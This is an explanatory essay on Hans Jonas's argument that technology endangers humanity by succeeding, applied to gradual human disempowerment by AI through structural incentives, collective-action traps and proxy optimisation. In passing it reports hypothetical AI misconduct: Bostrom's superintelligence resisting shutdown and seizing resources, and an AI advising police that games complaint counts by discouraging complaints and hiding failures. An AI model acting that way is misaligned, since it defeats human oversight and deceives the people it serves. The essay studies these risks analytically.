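# Catastrophe through technological success: Hans Jonas and gradual disempowerment by AI

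## Harm without malice, accident or breakdown

Catastrophe through success is catastrophe caused by the combined effects of technology that works as intended and that people use for ordinary good reasons. The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in the 1970s that modern technology threatens humanity most in this way, because its useful effects add up to changes nobody chose. Since 2019 several researchers have described a similar course for artificial intelligence (AI). In their accounts, people hand work and judgement to machines that do both well, and gradually lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture, even without an attack or a machine rebellion.

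### Antibiotics

Successful antibiotic treatments can add up to a harm. A doctor prescribes an antibiotic for pneumonia and the patient recovers. But the drug also kills susceptible bacteria among the huge, mostly harmless population that lives in and on the patient's body, and resistant bacteria multiply in the space they leave. Some of these can later cause disease in the same patient or in somebody else. In *Ethics and antibiotic resistance*, Jamrozik and Heriot (2022) attribute the vast majority of the resistance that medical treatment causes to this side effect, which biologists call bystander selection.

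Alexander Fleming, the discoverer of penicillin, blamed resistance on inadequate treatment. In 1945 he warned that doses too small to clear an infection would breed resistant microbes, which would pass from person to person until they killed someone, and that "the thoughtless person playing with penicillin treatment is morally responsible" for that death. On this account, resistance results from someone's mistake, and the remedy is larger doses and longer courses. Jamrozik and Heriot reply that the account is accurate only in a narrow set of situations, which exclude Fleming's own example of a throat infection. Drugs that kill a wider range of bacteria make bystander selection worse, and longer courses seem to do so too. A doctor who carefully followed Fleming's advice might therefore breed more resistance than a less careful one.

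Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues (2024), in *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021*, estimated that 1.14 million fewer people would have died in 2021 if patients with drug-resistant infections had instead caught infections that the drugs could treat, and 4.71 million fewer if they had not been infected at all. The second figure includes the first. The forecasts for 2050 are 1.91 million and 8.22 million. Between 1990 and 2021, deaths from resistance fell by more than half among children under five but rose by more than 80% among people aged 70 and over.

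Estimates of deaths from drug-resistant infections may be too low. Gavi's *Drug resistance could be behind twice as many Asian hospital deaths* (2026) describes a study that followed 10,000 patients in 19 Asian countries and found that resistance accounted for a far greater share of deaths from severe hospital infections than population models had suggested. Between 2018 and 2023, resistance rose for over 40% of the antibiotics that the World Health Organization (WHO) monitors, according to PAHO's *WHO warns of widespread resistance to common antibiotics worldwide* (2025). In November 2026 the WHO's interim head of antimicrobial resistance, Jean-Pierre Nyemazi, said that these infections had been "taking people's lives for years without us noticing it". Nearly nine in ten countries now have a plan against resistance, but only 42 say they fund, carry out and monitor theirs, as The Straits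 Times reported in *Drug-resistant infections putting modern medicine at risk, WHO warns* (2026).

Antibiotic resistance only partly fits the idea of harm through success, because antibiotics are often used badly. In *Global trends in inappropriate use of antibiotics, 2000–2021*, Mulchandani, Tiseo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 412 studies and estimated that about 30% of the antibiotics people take worldwide are inappropriate, for instance because the patient had no condition that called for one. Jamrozik and Heriot add that most resistance probably comes from widespread use for mild conditions, where the drug helps the patient only a little. Some doctors write these prescriptions to protect themselves, since colleagues are quicker to blame a doctor for treating too little than too much.

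*Do We Need to Put Society First?* (2006) points out that even appropriate use of antibiotics can help the patient and harm everyone else. It compares this to herders sharing a pasture, where each gains the whole value of an extra cow but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing. Giubilini (2019), in *Antibiotic resistance as a tragedy of the commons*, accepts the comparison and argues for a tax on antibiotics for minor infections that clear up by themselves. The comparison is not perfect either, because a herder gains from every extra cow, while a patient gains nothing from unnecessary pills. Resistant infections also strike mostly people who have taken antibiotics, so users bear a larger share of the harm than herders do.

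A catastrophe through success would have to be far worse than antibiotic resistance. It would have to be hard or impossible to undo, and bad enough that people would have done better to stop at some earlier point. Nobody would give up antibiotics to be rid of resistance. In *Burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance associated with modifiable human antibiotic consumption*, Singer and colleagues (2026) compared antibiotic use and resistance across 114 countries. They calculated that 10% less use would be associated with about 38,000 fewer deaths from resistance a year, or 0.50% of all deaths from bacterial disease. The estimate rests on correlations between countries, so it is a weak guide to what a cut would do in any one of them, but it suggests that a modest cut in use would bring a small benefit.

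### Hans Jonas

Jonas (1903–1993) was a German-born Jewish philosopher who studied under Martin Heidegger, left Germany after the Nazis came to power in 1933, and later taught in New York. According to Chernilo's chapter *Responsibility* (2017), Jonas never forgave Heidegger for endorsing Nazism and was troubled most by Heidegger's lack of remorse afterwards. The break was philosophical as well as personal. Jonas wondered what the point of philosophical genius was if it left a person without the most basic moral and political sense.

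Jonas's early research was on Gnosticism, a group of ancient religious movements whose followers felt like strangers in the world. He came to see the same estrangement in twentieth-century existentialism, and blamed it on the belief that life has no purpose and that humans have no significant relation to nature. He responded with a philosophy of biology. Even a very simple living thing has to keep itself going by constantly exchanging matter with its surroundings, and its own continuation matters to it. Jonas concluded that there was value in nature before there were humans to do the valuing. Modern science pictures nature as inert matter without purposes, and Jonas thought this picture owed its authority to the practical success of the technology that came with it, not to its philosophical merits.

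These concerns led Jonas to write *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979, in English 1984), in which he argues that technology is dangerous because it succeeds. The book was widely read in Germany while Green politics was on the rise. According to Chernilo, Jonas complained half-heartedly that readers had come to it because of the times and had taken less interest in its underlying theory of being, which he thought was the original part. He did not live to see today's AI, but he criticized cybernetics, the early science of control and communication in machines, because it too treated nature as inert.

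### Misuse, accidents and a sudden takeover

Most writing on the dangers of AI has been about more obvious ways for things to go wrong. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) observed in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that these dangers were usually sorted into two kinds, misuse and accident. Misuse risk is the risk that people use AI unethically, most clearly when they act with malice, for example by faking a politician's voice. Accident risk is the risk of harm from AI systems that behave in ways nobody intended, like a self-driving car that misreads the road and crashes. Both categories tend to focus attention on the last step before the harm, which leads to proposals to deter the bad user or repair the faulty system. Cases like the conscientious doctor's fit neither category, which is roughly why Zwetsloot and Dafoe added a structural perspective, concerned with the incentives and surroundings in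 which everyone acts.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, defines alignment as making or changing AI so that it meets intended behaviour, goals and values. People also use the word for the degree to which a system does what people want. In that sense it applies to institutions too, so a government can be more or less aligned with its citizens. The Consensus definition leaves open whose intentions count. A system that maximizes a company's sales may do exactly what the company wants while doing something its customers don't want.

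The same glossary defines an AI agent as an AI that can make plans to achieve goals and adapt as it works through tasks with many steps and uncertain outcomes. It acts on its surroundings with little or no human oversight, for instance by creating files, doing things on the web or delegating to other agents. An agent can therefore send a letter itself, whereas a chatbot that drafts one leaves somebody to decide whether to send it.

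Existential catastrophe covers more than extinction. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, compares the two most influential definitions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition covers the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The philosopher Toby Ord's definition is limited to humanity, and covers its extinction or an unrecoverable decline in its potential to thrive. A gradual loss of human influence could qualify only under the second part of each definition, and people disagree about whether powerlessness alone would be enough.

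Ord also requires a catastrophe to be a "single decisive event", as opposed to many events that are bad in sum, which is a problem for any gradual account. Taken strictly, this means a thousand small losses could never make an existential catastrophe, however badly they ended. That seems too strict, because a slow process can also pass a point of no return, and that point could be decisive even if nobody recognized it at the time. But the condition does show how much the standard vocabulary reflects one particular picture of how AI could end badly.

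In that picture, developers build a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human being, and give it a goal that differs from what they really want. Kasirzadeh sets out two theses from Bostrom that explain why this is dangerous. The orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence can be combined with any final goal, so a brilliant system could have a harmful or pointless aim. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that systems with very different final goals would share intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. In Bostrom's best-known example, a superintelligence tasked with making as many paperclips as possible kills people to stop them from turning it off, or turns their bodies into paperclips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats such scenarios as "loss of control", in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control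 and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. A system would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a position in the world that gave it the opportunity. Some experts find even extinction plausible; others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would catch the danger in time. The report classes these scenarios as malfunctions, alongside false answers and faulty code, which seems right because a machine that reliably did what people wanted would not behave this way.

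### What people now hand over to AI

Accounts of gradual disempowerment start from the ordinary spread of AI that people find useful. That spread has been fast. Bengio and colleagues reported in July 2026 that revenues from the most advanced models had grown by more than 400% in a year, and investment in AI during 2026 was on course to exceed the annual output of one of the world's thirty largest economies. Revenue is only a rough guide to how much people delegate to AI, since a customer who pays for a model may still check everything it produces.

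The growth of AI agents is more direct evidence. Companies released agents much faster in 2025 than before and gave them more autonomy. In early 2026, the open-source agent OpenClaw and its derivatives became the fastest-growing open-source projects in history. Doubts about reliability and security still keep many organizations from adopting agents, so better safety engineering, which everyone wants, will also remove one of the main reasons people have for doing work themselves.

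According to Bengio and colleagues, leading AI companies increasingly use AI to oversee other AI inside the company, including in safety evaluations, so human staff may struggle to understand and verify the oversight system itself. This is understandable, because the volume of material is enormous and an AI reviewer can get through far more of it than a person can. Each such decision may well make the checking better, but it also removes human review from a step that used to have it.

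The same applies to a firm that lets an AI agent handle its purchasing, or a ministry that lets one sort applications. If the agent is cheaper and makes fewer mistakes, the people in charge have a good reason to use it and would struggle to justify not doing so. The question is whether a series of steps, each an improvement, can end in a catastrophe, and whether AI is such a case.

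## Hans Jonas on why technology's successes are dangerous

In September 1972, Jonas presented most of his argument that improvements can add up to a catastrophe to a congress of scholars of religion in Los Angeles. *Technology and Responsibility* (Jonas, 1972), the paper he gave there, begins with moral philosophy because he thought modern technology had removed something that all earlier ethics relied on. He says more about why success in particular is the problem in his 1979 book and a 1982 essay.

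### What earlier ethics took for granted

According to Jonas, earlier moral philosophers assumed that the human condition never changed, that people could therefore work out fairly easily what was good for them, and that nobody's actions reached very far. He illustrates this with a chorus from Sophocles' *Antigone*, which marvels at the cleverness of humans who cross the winter sea, catch fish and birds in nets, and plough, year after year, an Earth it calls deathless and unwearied. On Jonas's reading, the Greeks assumed that ploughing did the Earth no lasting harm and that fishing would never empty the sea. People could do great good or evil to each other inside their cities, but they couldn't upset nature as a whole, so they had no reason to feel responsible for it.

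Ethics therefore covered people who were alive at the same time and dealt with each other. "Love thy neighbor as thyself" is one such rule. Following it takes goodwill and some judgement but no science, and Kant thought that even the most ordinary intelligence could work out what morality required. Because of what Jonas calls the "short arm of human power", people did not need a "long arm of predictive knowledge" to act well, and nobody blamed them for the remote effects of an act that was well meant and well considered.

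This history is somewhat oversimplified. Plato's *Critias* compares the land around Athens to the bones of a wasted body because its soil had washed away, so at least one Greek writer knew that land could wear out. Jonas also knew of exceptions, and *The Imperative of Responsibility* has a section on earlier forms of ethics concerned with the future. But his argument needs only the weaker claim that people could usually ignore the remote effects of their actions without doing much damage. That seems roughly right for a world with few people and weak tools.

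### Effects that add up

Modern technology changed this, in Jonas's view, because its effects reach across the planet and far into the future, even when people use it for ordinary, immediate purposes. The effects are often irreversible. They also accumulate, so each person acts in a world that earlier uses have altered. Jonas concludes that technological change passes through "none but unprecedented situations, for which the lessons of experience are powerless". The accumulation may even destroy the conditions that made the activity possible.

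The cod fishery off Newfoundland illustrates how success can be dangerous, although the example isn't Jonas's own. Trawlers with sonar and powerful engines kept finding the fish that remained, so catches stayed good while the stock shrank. The good catches helped mislead scientists who relied on them into overestimating how many fish were left. Canada closed the fishery in 1992 and did not reopen it commercially until 2024, with a small quota.

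If actions have effects like these, goodwill and common sense are no longer enough. Jonas concludes that people have a duty to learn the remote consequences of what they do. He also thinks they can never fully carry it out, because they know more about how to build things than about how to predict the results. He calls for a new kind of humility because of the excess of "our power to act over our power to foresee" and to judge. He considers ignorance of the ultimate consequences itself a reason for restraint.

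Jonas argues that people who might be doing great harm without meaning to would carry on because success changes what they want. "If nothing succeeds like success, nothing also entraps like success," he writes. People once made tools to meet a limited need and could stop when they had met it. Now technological advance itself has come to look like humanity's calling. Running the artificial surroundings that people have built takes constant ingenuity, which brings further success. That success wins still more money and prestige for the same abilities, leaving less of both for everything else in human life.

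### Captive beneficiaries

In the preface to the English edition of *The Imperative of Responsibility*, Jonas contrasts this slow process with nuclear war. He writes that sane fear makes sudden nuclear destruction relatively easy to avoid, but that the slow, long-term and cumulative threat is much harder to counter (quoted in Lopes, 2025, *A Filosofia da Tecnologia em Hans Jonas*). He later said that the cumulative effect of using technology every day, even peacefully, had made ethics his concern for the rest of his life, more than the bomb had.

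Jonas probably worried too little about nuclear war. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had to judge on thin evidence that it was a false alarm. But Jonas's contrast between nuclear war and the peaceful uses of technology doesn't depend on nuclear war being easy to prevent. Almost everyone has a reason to help prevent a nuclear war because hardly anybody would gain from one, whereas almost everyone gains from the peaceful uses of technology and so has a reason to continue them.

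Jonas calls people in this position "captive beneficiaries", a phrase that a review in the Claremont Review of Books quotes from the preface. The benefits are real, but people are captive because they have come to depend on them. The residents of a city fed by mechanized farms can't simply give up tractors when they learn what diesel does to the climate. No one has to deceive or force people into this position, and they can fully understand the harm and still have no acceptable way to stop contributing to it.

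The fifth chapter of the book traces the problem to Francis Bacon, the English philosopher (1561–1626) who saw knowledge as power over nature and wanted people to use it to improve their lives. Jonas calls this the Baconian ideal, and he thinks it became dangerous because it succeeded so well. Its economic success let people produce more goods, and more kinds of goods, with less labour, so more of them could live well, but they also took more from nature and put more waste back. Its biological success was that the population multiplied. As the Claremont Review of Books describes the argument, the two kinds of growth then begin to undermine each other, because rising consumption and rising numbers compete for the same dwindling resources. Total consumption is the number of people times what each consumes, so if both double, it quadruples. A stable population could decide that it had enough,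 but a growing one needs more just to maintain its standard of living.

Jonas distinguishes three degrees of power (quoted in Rosół, 2020, *The Notion of Power in Hans Jonas' Das Prinzip Verantwortung*). First-degree power is power over a nature that seems inexhaustible. It becomes second-degree power when people lose control of it and feel compelled to do whatever it makes possible. Third-degree power, or power over power, would mean regaining the ability to limit this process "before the halt is called by catastrophe itself".

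Rosół explains the degrees differently, taking the first to be the influence that any living thing, even a bacterium, has on its surroundings, and the second to be the use of tools. This doesn't fit the passage well, because people at Jonas's first degree already have technology. The second degree differs in that they no longer decide how far to use it.

### From being able to having to

Jonas's clearest explanation of how people lose control of their technological power is in his essay *Technology as a Subject for Ethics* (1982). Šimek's *Etika techniky podle Hanse Jonase* identifies five features of technology in the essay that call for new ethical thinking. Technology's effects are ambivalent, people have to use it once they have it, and it reaches across the world and far into the future. It also means that ethics can no longer concern only human beings, and it raises metaphysical questions,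 such as why humanity should exist at all.

Jonas considered technology ambivalent, and not only because people can misuse it. According to Lopes, he held that technology has a threatening side even when people use it with goodwill for its most legitimate purposes, and that the danger lies more in success than in failure. If so, banning the bad uses would not remove the danger, because the good uses carry it too. For example, correctly prescribed antibiotics can still breed resistance.

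Jonas thought that using a technology becomes compulsory once people have it. He said that having a technology is more like being able to breathe than being able to speak, because people can stay silent but have to breathe (translated from the German by de Oliveira, 2025, in *Technology as a Threat to the Image of Human Being*). Once people have developed a new possibility on a small scale, they come under pressure to apply it on an ever larger scale, until it becomes a permanent necessity of life.

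The car shows how this can happen without anyone intending it. The first people to buy cars could live further from work and shop wherever they liked. As more people bought cars, shops moved to the edge of town and bus companies lost passengers and cut services. Each buyer had freely made a choice that improved their own life, but together their choices meant that people who would have been content without a car eventually needed one to buy food.

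In an earlier essay that Šimek summarizes, Jonas describes how technology also gives people new aims. Craftsmen before the industrial age mostly looked for better means to ends people had always had. Modern engineers also invent things nobody had thought of wanting, and these often become necessities, which give engineers more work. Jonas lists several pressures that keep this going, including competition, the pursuit of profit, population growth, and the dependence of large states on technology to hold themselves together. He thinks they all rest on the belief that there is always something new and better to discover. The list makes the theory less mysterious, since the compulsion comes largely from other people and institutions. But the theory also becomes less distinctive, because an economist could accept most of the list without any philosophy of technology.

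Jonas also warned against saying simply that technology has made us more powerful. Lopes reports that Jonas argued in 1979 that humanity as a whole may well have become more powerful, but individuals have become more tied to technology and more subject to the compulsions it creates. A civilization could therefore gain capabilities for centuries while its members had less and less say over how it used them, a possibility that matters for any account of lost influence, including the recent ones about AI.

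### From treating patients to managing people

Most of Jonas's examples concern damage to nature or changes to the human body. Behaviour control, by which he means using drugs or brain electrodes to change how people act, comes closest to a loss of human agency. Jonas assumes that doctors would develop these methods for good reasons. Relieving mental patients of distressing symptoms seems clearly beneficial and is part of the ordinary work of medicine.

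A method that treats a patient's condition can also be used to manage people whom society finds difficult. Modern mass societies have plenty of unruly behaviour, and those who have to deal with it would be very tempted to use such a method. Jonas wonders whether schools might give children drugs to make them willing to learn, or whether officials might calm aggressive people electronically. Businesses might want to improve their employees' performance. It might even become possible to make people feel content for no particular reason.

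Jonas sets aside the two most common objections to such treatment, lack of consent and harmful side effects, and says his worry holds with or without them. Even a safe and voluntary treatment would put a mechanism in place of "the human way of dealing with human problems", such as persuading a child that a lesson is worth learning. Each time this happens, people take another step "from responsible subjects to programmed behavior systems", even if neither the doctor nor the teacher wants a society of that kind.

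The argument depends on a prediction that the move from medicine to social management will be easy. So far this has come true only in part, if at all. Surgeons have been implanting electrodes to treat Parkinson's disease since the late 1980s, and deep brain stimulation is still almost entirely a treatment for patients who want it. Drugs for attention disorders are a harder case. Millions of schoolchildren now take them, and people disagree about how much this reflects better diagnosis and how much schools' need for children to sit still. Jonas would probably have said that the two were becoming difficult to tell apart.

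Jonas thought people could lose something similar in a world where machines did all the necessary work. The Marxist philosopher Ernst Bloch had hoped that technology would remove drudgery until jobs and hobbies became the same thing. In passages quoted by the Claremont Review of Books, Jonas objects that people in such a world could not hide from themselves that "what they are doing does not really matter". They could do it badly, or not at all, with little consequence. He also thought that once hobbies became duties, they would need public supervision, so people would lose freedom as well as spontaneity.

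### A duty to keep humanity going

None of this shows that people ought to prevent such outcomes, and Jonas didn't think traditional ethics could show it. Kant's categorical imperative tells people to act only on principles that they could will everyone to follow. This tests only for consistency, and a person can consistently want the present generation to be happy even if that means there will be no later ones. So Jonas proposes a different imperative, which allows people to do only what is compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life". He includes "genuine" because he wants humans to remain capable of responsibility, not merely to survive.

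Under Kant's imperative, an individual imagines everyone acting the same way. Jonas's imperative is mainly for public policy, because one person's conduct rarely affects whether humanity continues, and it concerns the actual combined effects of what people do. Jonas accepts that his imperative needs a foundation outside ordinary morality, and that only metaphysics could ultimately provide one. He says humanity ought to continue even if there were always more unhappiness than happiness in the world, which many people would reject. But someone who cares about future people for more ordinary reasons can still accept much of his warning.

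In the 1972 lecture, Jonas doubted that fear could motivate people to obey such an imperative. He thought fear works for dangers close enough to hit us but fails for distant ones, which mostly look small and harmless at first. In the book he therefore proposed a "heuristics of fear", in which people deliberately imagine distant harms and let themselves be moved by them, partly because a threat to something helps us see what we value in it. He also argued that when the stakes are high enough, people should give more weight to a bad forecast than to a good one.

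One objection is that holding back has unknown consequences too. If doctors in the 1940s had refused to use penicillin until they understood its remote effects, a great many people would have died. But Jonas's rule is narrower than his general remarks about ignorance suggest. The Claremont Review of Books quotes his principle that nobody may gamble with the existence or essence of humanity as a whole. This allows ordinary risks, including large ones. It gives much less guidance when both acting and holding back might end in disaster, or when people can't agree on whether a danger threatens humanity's existence or essence.

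### Two meanings of success

The claim that technology is dangerous because it succeeds sounds paradoxical, partly because it uses "success" in two senses. A single use of a technology succeeds if it does what the user wanted, while Bacon's project succeeds if it improves human life on the whole. If the project ended in catastrophe, it would have failed by its own standard, however well each engine or drug had worked. One could therefore object that Jonas is describing a familiar kind of failure, in which many people each do what is best for themselves and together produce something none of them wants.

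That seems correct, but success still matters to the argument. A technology that didn't work would never spread widely enough to threaten the planet. People also usually notice when something fails and try to fix it, but a product that works gives them no such warning. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that manufacturers introduced around 1930 to replace toxic and flammable refrigerants, illustrate both points. They were so safe in the kitchen that they spread around the world. They were safe because they hardly reacted with anything, which also let them last long enough to drift up to the ozone layer, where sunlight broke them apart and released chlorine that destroys ozone.

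The harm from CFCs was a side effect, though, and engineers could in principle remove it and keep the benefit. Jonas's argument is more interesting where the intended effects add up to harm. His best example is a much longer lifespan, which he treats as a gift almost anyone would want. In a population of constant size, the number of births each year equals the population divided by the average lifespan. With 8 billion people and a lifespan of 73 years, that is about 110 million births a year; if people lived twice as long, it would be about 55 million. There would be far fewer young people, and Jonas feared that the world would lose their fresh way of seeing it. Whether or not he was right to mind, engineers could not fix this by making the treatment work better. The same applies to behaviour control if the harm is that people become manageable.

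### How well the argument has held up

Apart from the duty itself, most of Jonas's premises are empirical, and he states some of them too strongly. One is that people always have to use what they can make, but airlines gave up supersonic passenger flight in 2003, and no country has taken up human cloning. Few people had come to rely on either technology. The premise is more plausible if it covers only technologies that people have already arranged their lives around, like the car. It then implies that refusing a technology is still fairly easy before everyone has adapted to it.

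Jonas's argument also requires the compulsion to be weaker than some of his language suggests. If humans had really lost all control to second-degree power, they could not acquire power over it, and calling on them to take responsibility would be pointless. Lopes argues that Jonas was not a strict determinist, since he believed that the human freedom that created technology could also limit it. General arguments about the nature of technology won't settle how much of that freedom remains.

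The ozone layer is the best evidence that people still have quite a lot of control over technology. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy ozone, and in 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole over Antarctica. Two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, under which countries have since phased out almost all of these chemicals. The United Nations' 2022 scientific assessment expected the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040, and over Antarctica by about 2066. Although nobody had foreseen the hole, knowledge of the harm did not lag hopelessly behind the power to cause it, and the damage was slowly reversible. Conditions were unusually favourable, because only a small number of companies made CFCs, substitutes were within reach, and the threat of skin cancer was immediate enough for ordinary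 fear to prompt action. Even so, the main substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments had to agree in 2016 to cut those as well.

Population growth has fit Jonas's argument less well. The population has grown from about 4.4 billion in 1979 to about 8.3 billion, but average births per woman have fallen from nearly four to a little over two, and the United Nations expects the population to peak in the 2080s. In most countries, births fell without coercion. Couples chose smaller families when fewer children died and women had more education and access to contraception. The same scientific and economic success that had made the population grow later helped slow its growth, a possibility that Jonas's account of self-reinforcing growth leaves little room for.

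Jonas wrote that "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming," so it would be unfair to mock alarmists afterwards if things turned out less badly than they had warned. This is a fair defence in the case of ozone, where governments acted because of the warnings. It is much weaker for population, because fertility fell in many countries for reasons that had little to do with the warnings. If the defence applied whether or not a warning had any effect, nothing that happened could ever count against a pessimist.

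Climate change is the best evidence for Jonas's argument. He warned in 1979 that raising the whole world to rich countries' living standards would use up fossil fuels and drastically change the climate, as the Claremont Review of Books recounts. He was wrong to worry about the fuel running out, since more than enough remains to do serious damage. But atmospheric carbon dioxide rose from about 337 parts per million in 1979 to about 425 in 2024, and annual emissions from fossil fuels nearly doubled. Most of this came from people heating their homes, travelling to work and making things that other people wanted.

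Ignorance explains little of the recent increase in emissions. Governments signed a treaty on climate change in 1992 and have had increasingly good forecasts since, so the lag of prediction behind power matters less than the dependence of billions of people on what causes the harm. Emissions have fallen in some rich countries, including Britain, but largely because power companies replaced coal with gas, wind and solar power. CFC use also fell once refrigerators could use other chemicals. In both cases people restrained a harmful technology mainly by replacing it with another that did the same job, which is easier than the self-limitation Jonas meant by power over power.

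## Structural accounts: how incentives turn working AI into a risk

Jonas listed competition and the pursuit of profit among the pressures that keep technology advancing, but he said little about how they work. Zwetsloot and Dafoe made such pressures the main subject of their structural perspective on AI risk. They argued that AI can change people's surroundings in ways that push even competent, well-meaning people towards dangerous choices. Existing incentives can also lead people to build or use AI dangerously.

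### Railways, brakes and avalanches

The railways of 1914 are their example of a technology that worked and may still have done great harm. European armies needed trains to mobilize, and the timetables interlocked so tightly that governments had to decide quickly and mobilize fully or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, this helped turn a crisis among mostly defensive governments into a world war. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, and belief in the timetables may have mattered as much as the timetables themselves. On 1 August, the Kaiser asked his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the army east against Russia instead of west against France. Moltke replied that it was impossible, but the general in charge of the army's railways later wrote a book to prove that he could have moved the army east.

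AI might put governments under similar pressure. A nuclear power deters attack by being able to strike back, which requires some of its weapons to survive. If AI helped a rival find its submarines and mobile missiles, the nuclear power might feel forced to fire first in a crisis, before it lost them. AI would then have made war more likely even if no AI system took part in the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe leave open how plausible this is. They also mention less dramatic possibilities, such as AI giving large companies a further advantage over small ones.

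Their example of incentives affecting AI is a crash in March 2018, when one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The car's vision system, which commentators first blamed, had detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

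The technical explanation was better than this suggests. In November 2019, after Zwetsloot and Dafoe had written, US investigators reported that the software repeatedly changed whether it classified Herzberg as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and so failed to predict her path. But a better vision system would not have removed the pressure to switch off the brake. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) find common organizational pressures behind the *Challenger* disaster, the Three Mile Island accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and argue that AI developers face them too. All their cases are disasters, so the study can't show how often organizations under the same pressures avoid one.

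Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such situations to an avalanche. It may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than which skier set off the snow, since another skier might have done the same. They suggest testing whether the level of risk would stay about the same if one agent behaved differently. Herzberg's death doesn't fit this test well, since one stubborn engineer might have saved her. The broader question of whether some company under the same pressure would sooner or later have killed someone fits it better.

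*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that Dafoe co-wrote, turns the test into a definition of structural risks. These are harms that arise when several people, organizations or AI systems interact, and that nobody could have prevented just by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls.

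### A trap for a hundred firms

An example shows how a risk can pass the test. Suppose that 100 firms are each deciding whether to hand their decisions over to AI. A firm that does so gains 5, but each of the 100 firms loses 0.1 with every handover, perhaps because the market becomes harder to understand and correct.

| Other firms that hand over | Result for a firm that abstains | Result for a firm that hands over |
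| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 4.9 |
| 49 | −4.9 | 0 |
| 99 | −9.9 | −5 |

A firm is 4.9 better off if it hands over, whatever the others do. So all of them do, and each ends at 5 − (100 × 0.1) = −5. If they had all refrained, each would have had 0. A lone abstainer would end at −9.9 and improve every other firm's result only from −5 to −4.9. This could happen even if no firm were greedy or mistaken and all 100 had seen the table in advance.

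The early results would also be encouraging. As long as fewer than 50 firms have handed over, each of them is better off than when it started, and only the firms that held back have lost anything. An observer comparing the two groups would conclude that handing over was the successful strategy.

Persuading firms one at a time would not break the trap, and neither would giving every firm the same subsidy, because each firm would still do 4.9 better by handing over than by holding back. A tax or legal liability of more than 4.9 per handover would break it, and so would an agreement that the firms could enforce. A promise alone would not, since each firm would gain by breaking it. The agreement wouldn't strictly need all 100 firms. If 51 held back while the other 49 handed over, each of the 51 would lose 4.9, slightly less than the 5 it would lose if all 100 handed over. But each would much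 rather be one of the 49, which would each end up 0.1 ahead. Engineers could also remove the trap by making handovers less harmful. If each handover harmed every firm by less than 0.05, all 100 could hand over and come out ahead.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) analyses a trap of this kind in which the shared harm is lost sales. A firm that replaces a worker with AI saves *s* per task. The worker then has less to spend, which costs the sector's *N* firms *ℓ* in total sales, or *ℓ*/*N* each. A firm therefore gains from automating whenever *s* is greater than *ℓ*/*N*, even though the firms as a group gain only if *s* is greater than *ℓ*. In one illustration, AI costs 30% of a worker's wage, workers spend half their income in the sector, and those who lose their jobs recover 30% of their lost income. With a very large number of firms, each automates twice as many tasks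 as would maximise their joint profits.

In the model, more productive AI increases excess automation, because each firm automates further to take customers from its rivals, and these gains cancel out when every firm does it. A universal basic income would help workers, but neither it nor a tax on profits would change the incentive to automate. Retraining and profit-sharing would reduce the excess. In the basic version of the model, only a tax on each automated task, set at *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*), eliminates it, because the tax makes each firm pay for the sales its rivals lose when it automates.

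These results depend on displaced workers losing income overall. If they moved to better-paid jobs, automation would increase sales and firms would do too little of it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider this less likely, since workers displaced in the past have suffered large and lasting losses. Their model concerns spending, so it doesn't show how much, if at all, firms harm each other or anyone else when they take people out of decisions.

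Competition does not always make things worse. In another formal model, *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), competition generally leads firms that build on someone else's AI to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profits. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) warns that liability and the commercial value of reliable systems can also change the outcome, so the effect of competition has to be established case by case. Some experimental evidence suggests that competition can reduce safety. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human participants competed in a simplified race to develop AI, and falling behind led them to make less safe choices.

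Whether companies prevent a harm probably depends largely on who notices it and who suffers it. Customers can punish a company whose product fails when they use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and a slow loss of human influence would be all three. The 100 firms have a common interest in stopping because they bear the harm themselves. If the public bore it instead, the firms could coordinate perfectly and still continue.

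### Getting what is measured

Competition can explain why firms hand decisions to AI, but not why the decisions would turn out badly for people. The first part of *What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, offers an explanation. It starts by distinguishing goals whose success can be measured quickly from goals whose success can't. If someone wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, they can try many messages and keep the ones that work. But trial and error isn't enough if they want to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. They have to understand the question, because no quick measurement shows whether they have succeeded.

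Machine learning is very good at trial and error, so Christiano expects it to widen the gap between what people can measure and what they care about. People would try to direct it with measurable stand-ins, such as profit for value to customers, or the number of complaints for the quality of policing. These stand-ins work reasonably well while the easiest way to improve the number is to improve the thing itself, but a more powerful search finds other ways. An AI system that advised a police force could reduce complaints by discouraging people from making them, and could make people feel safer by hiding the force's failures.

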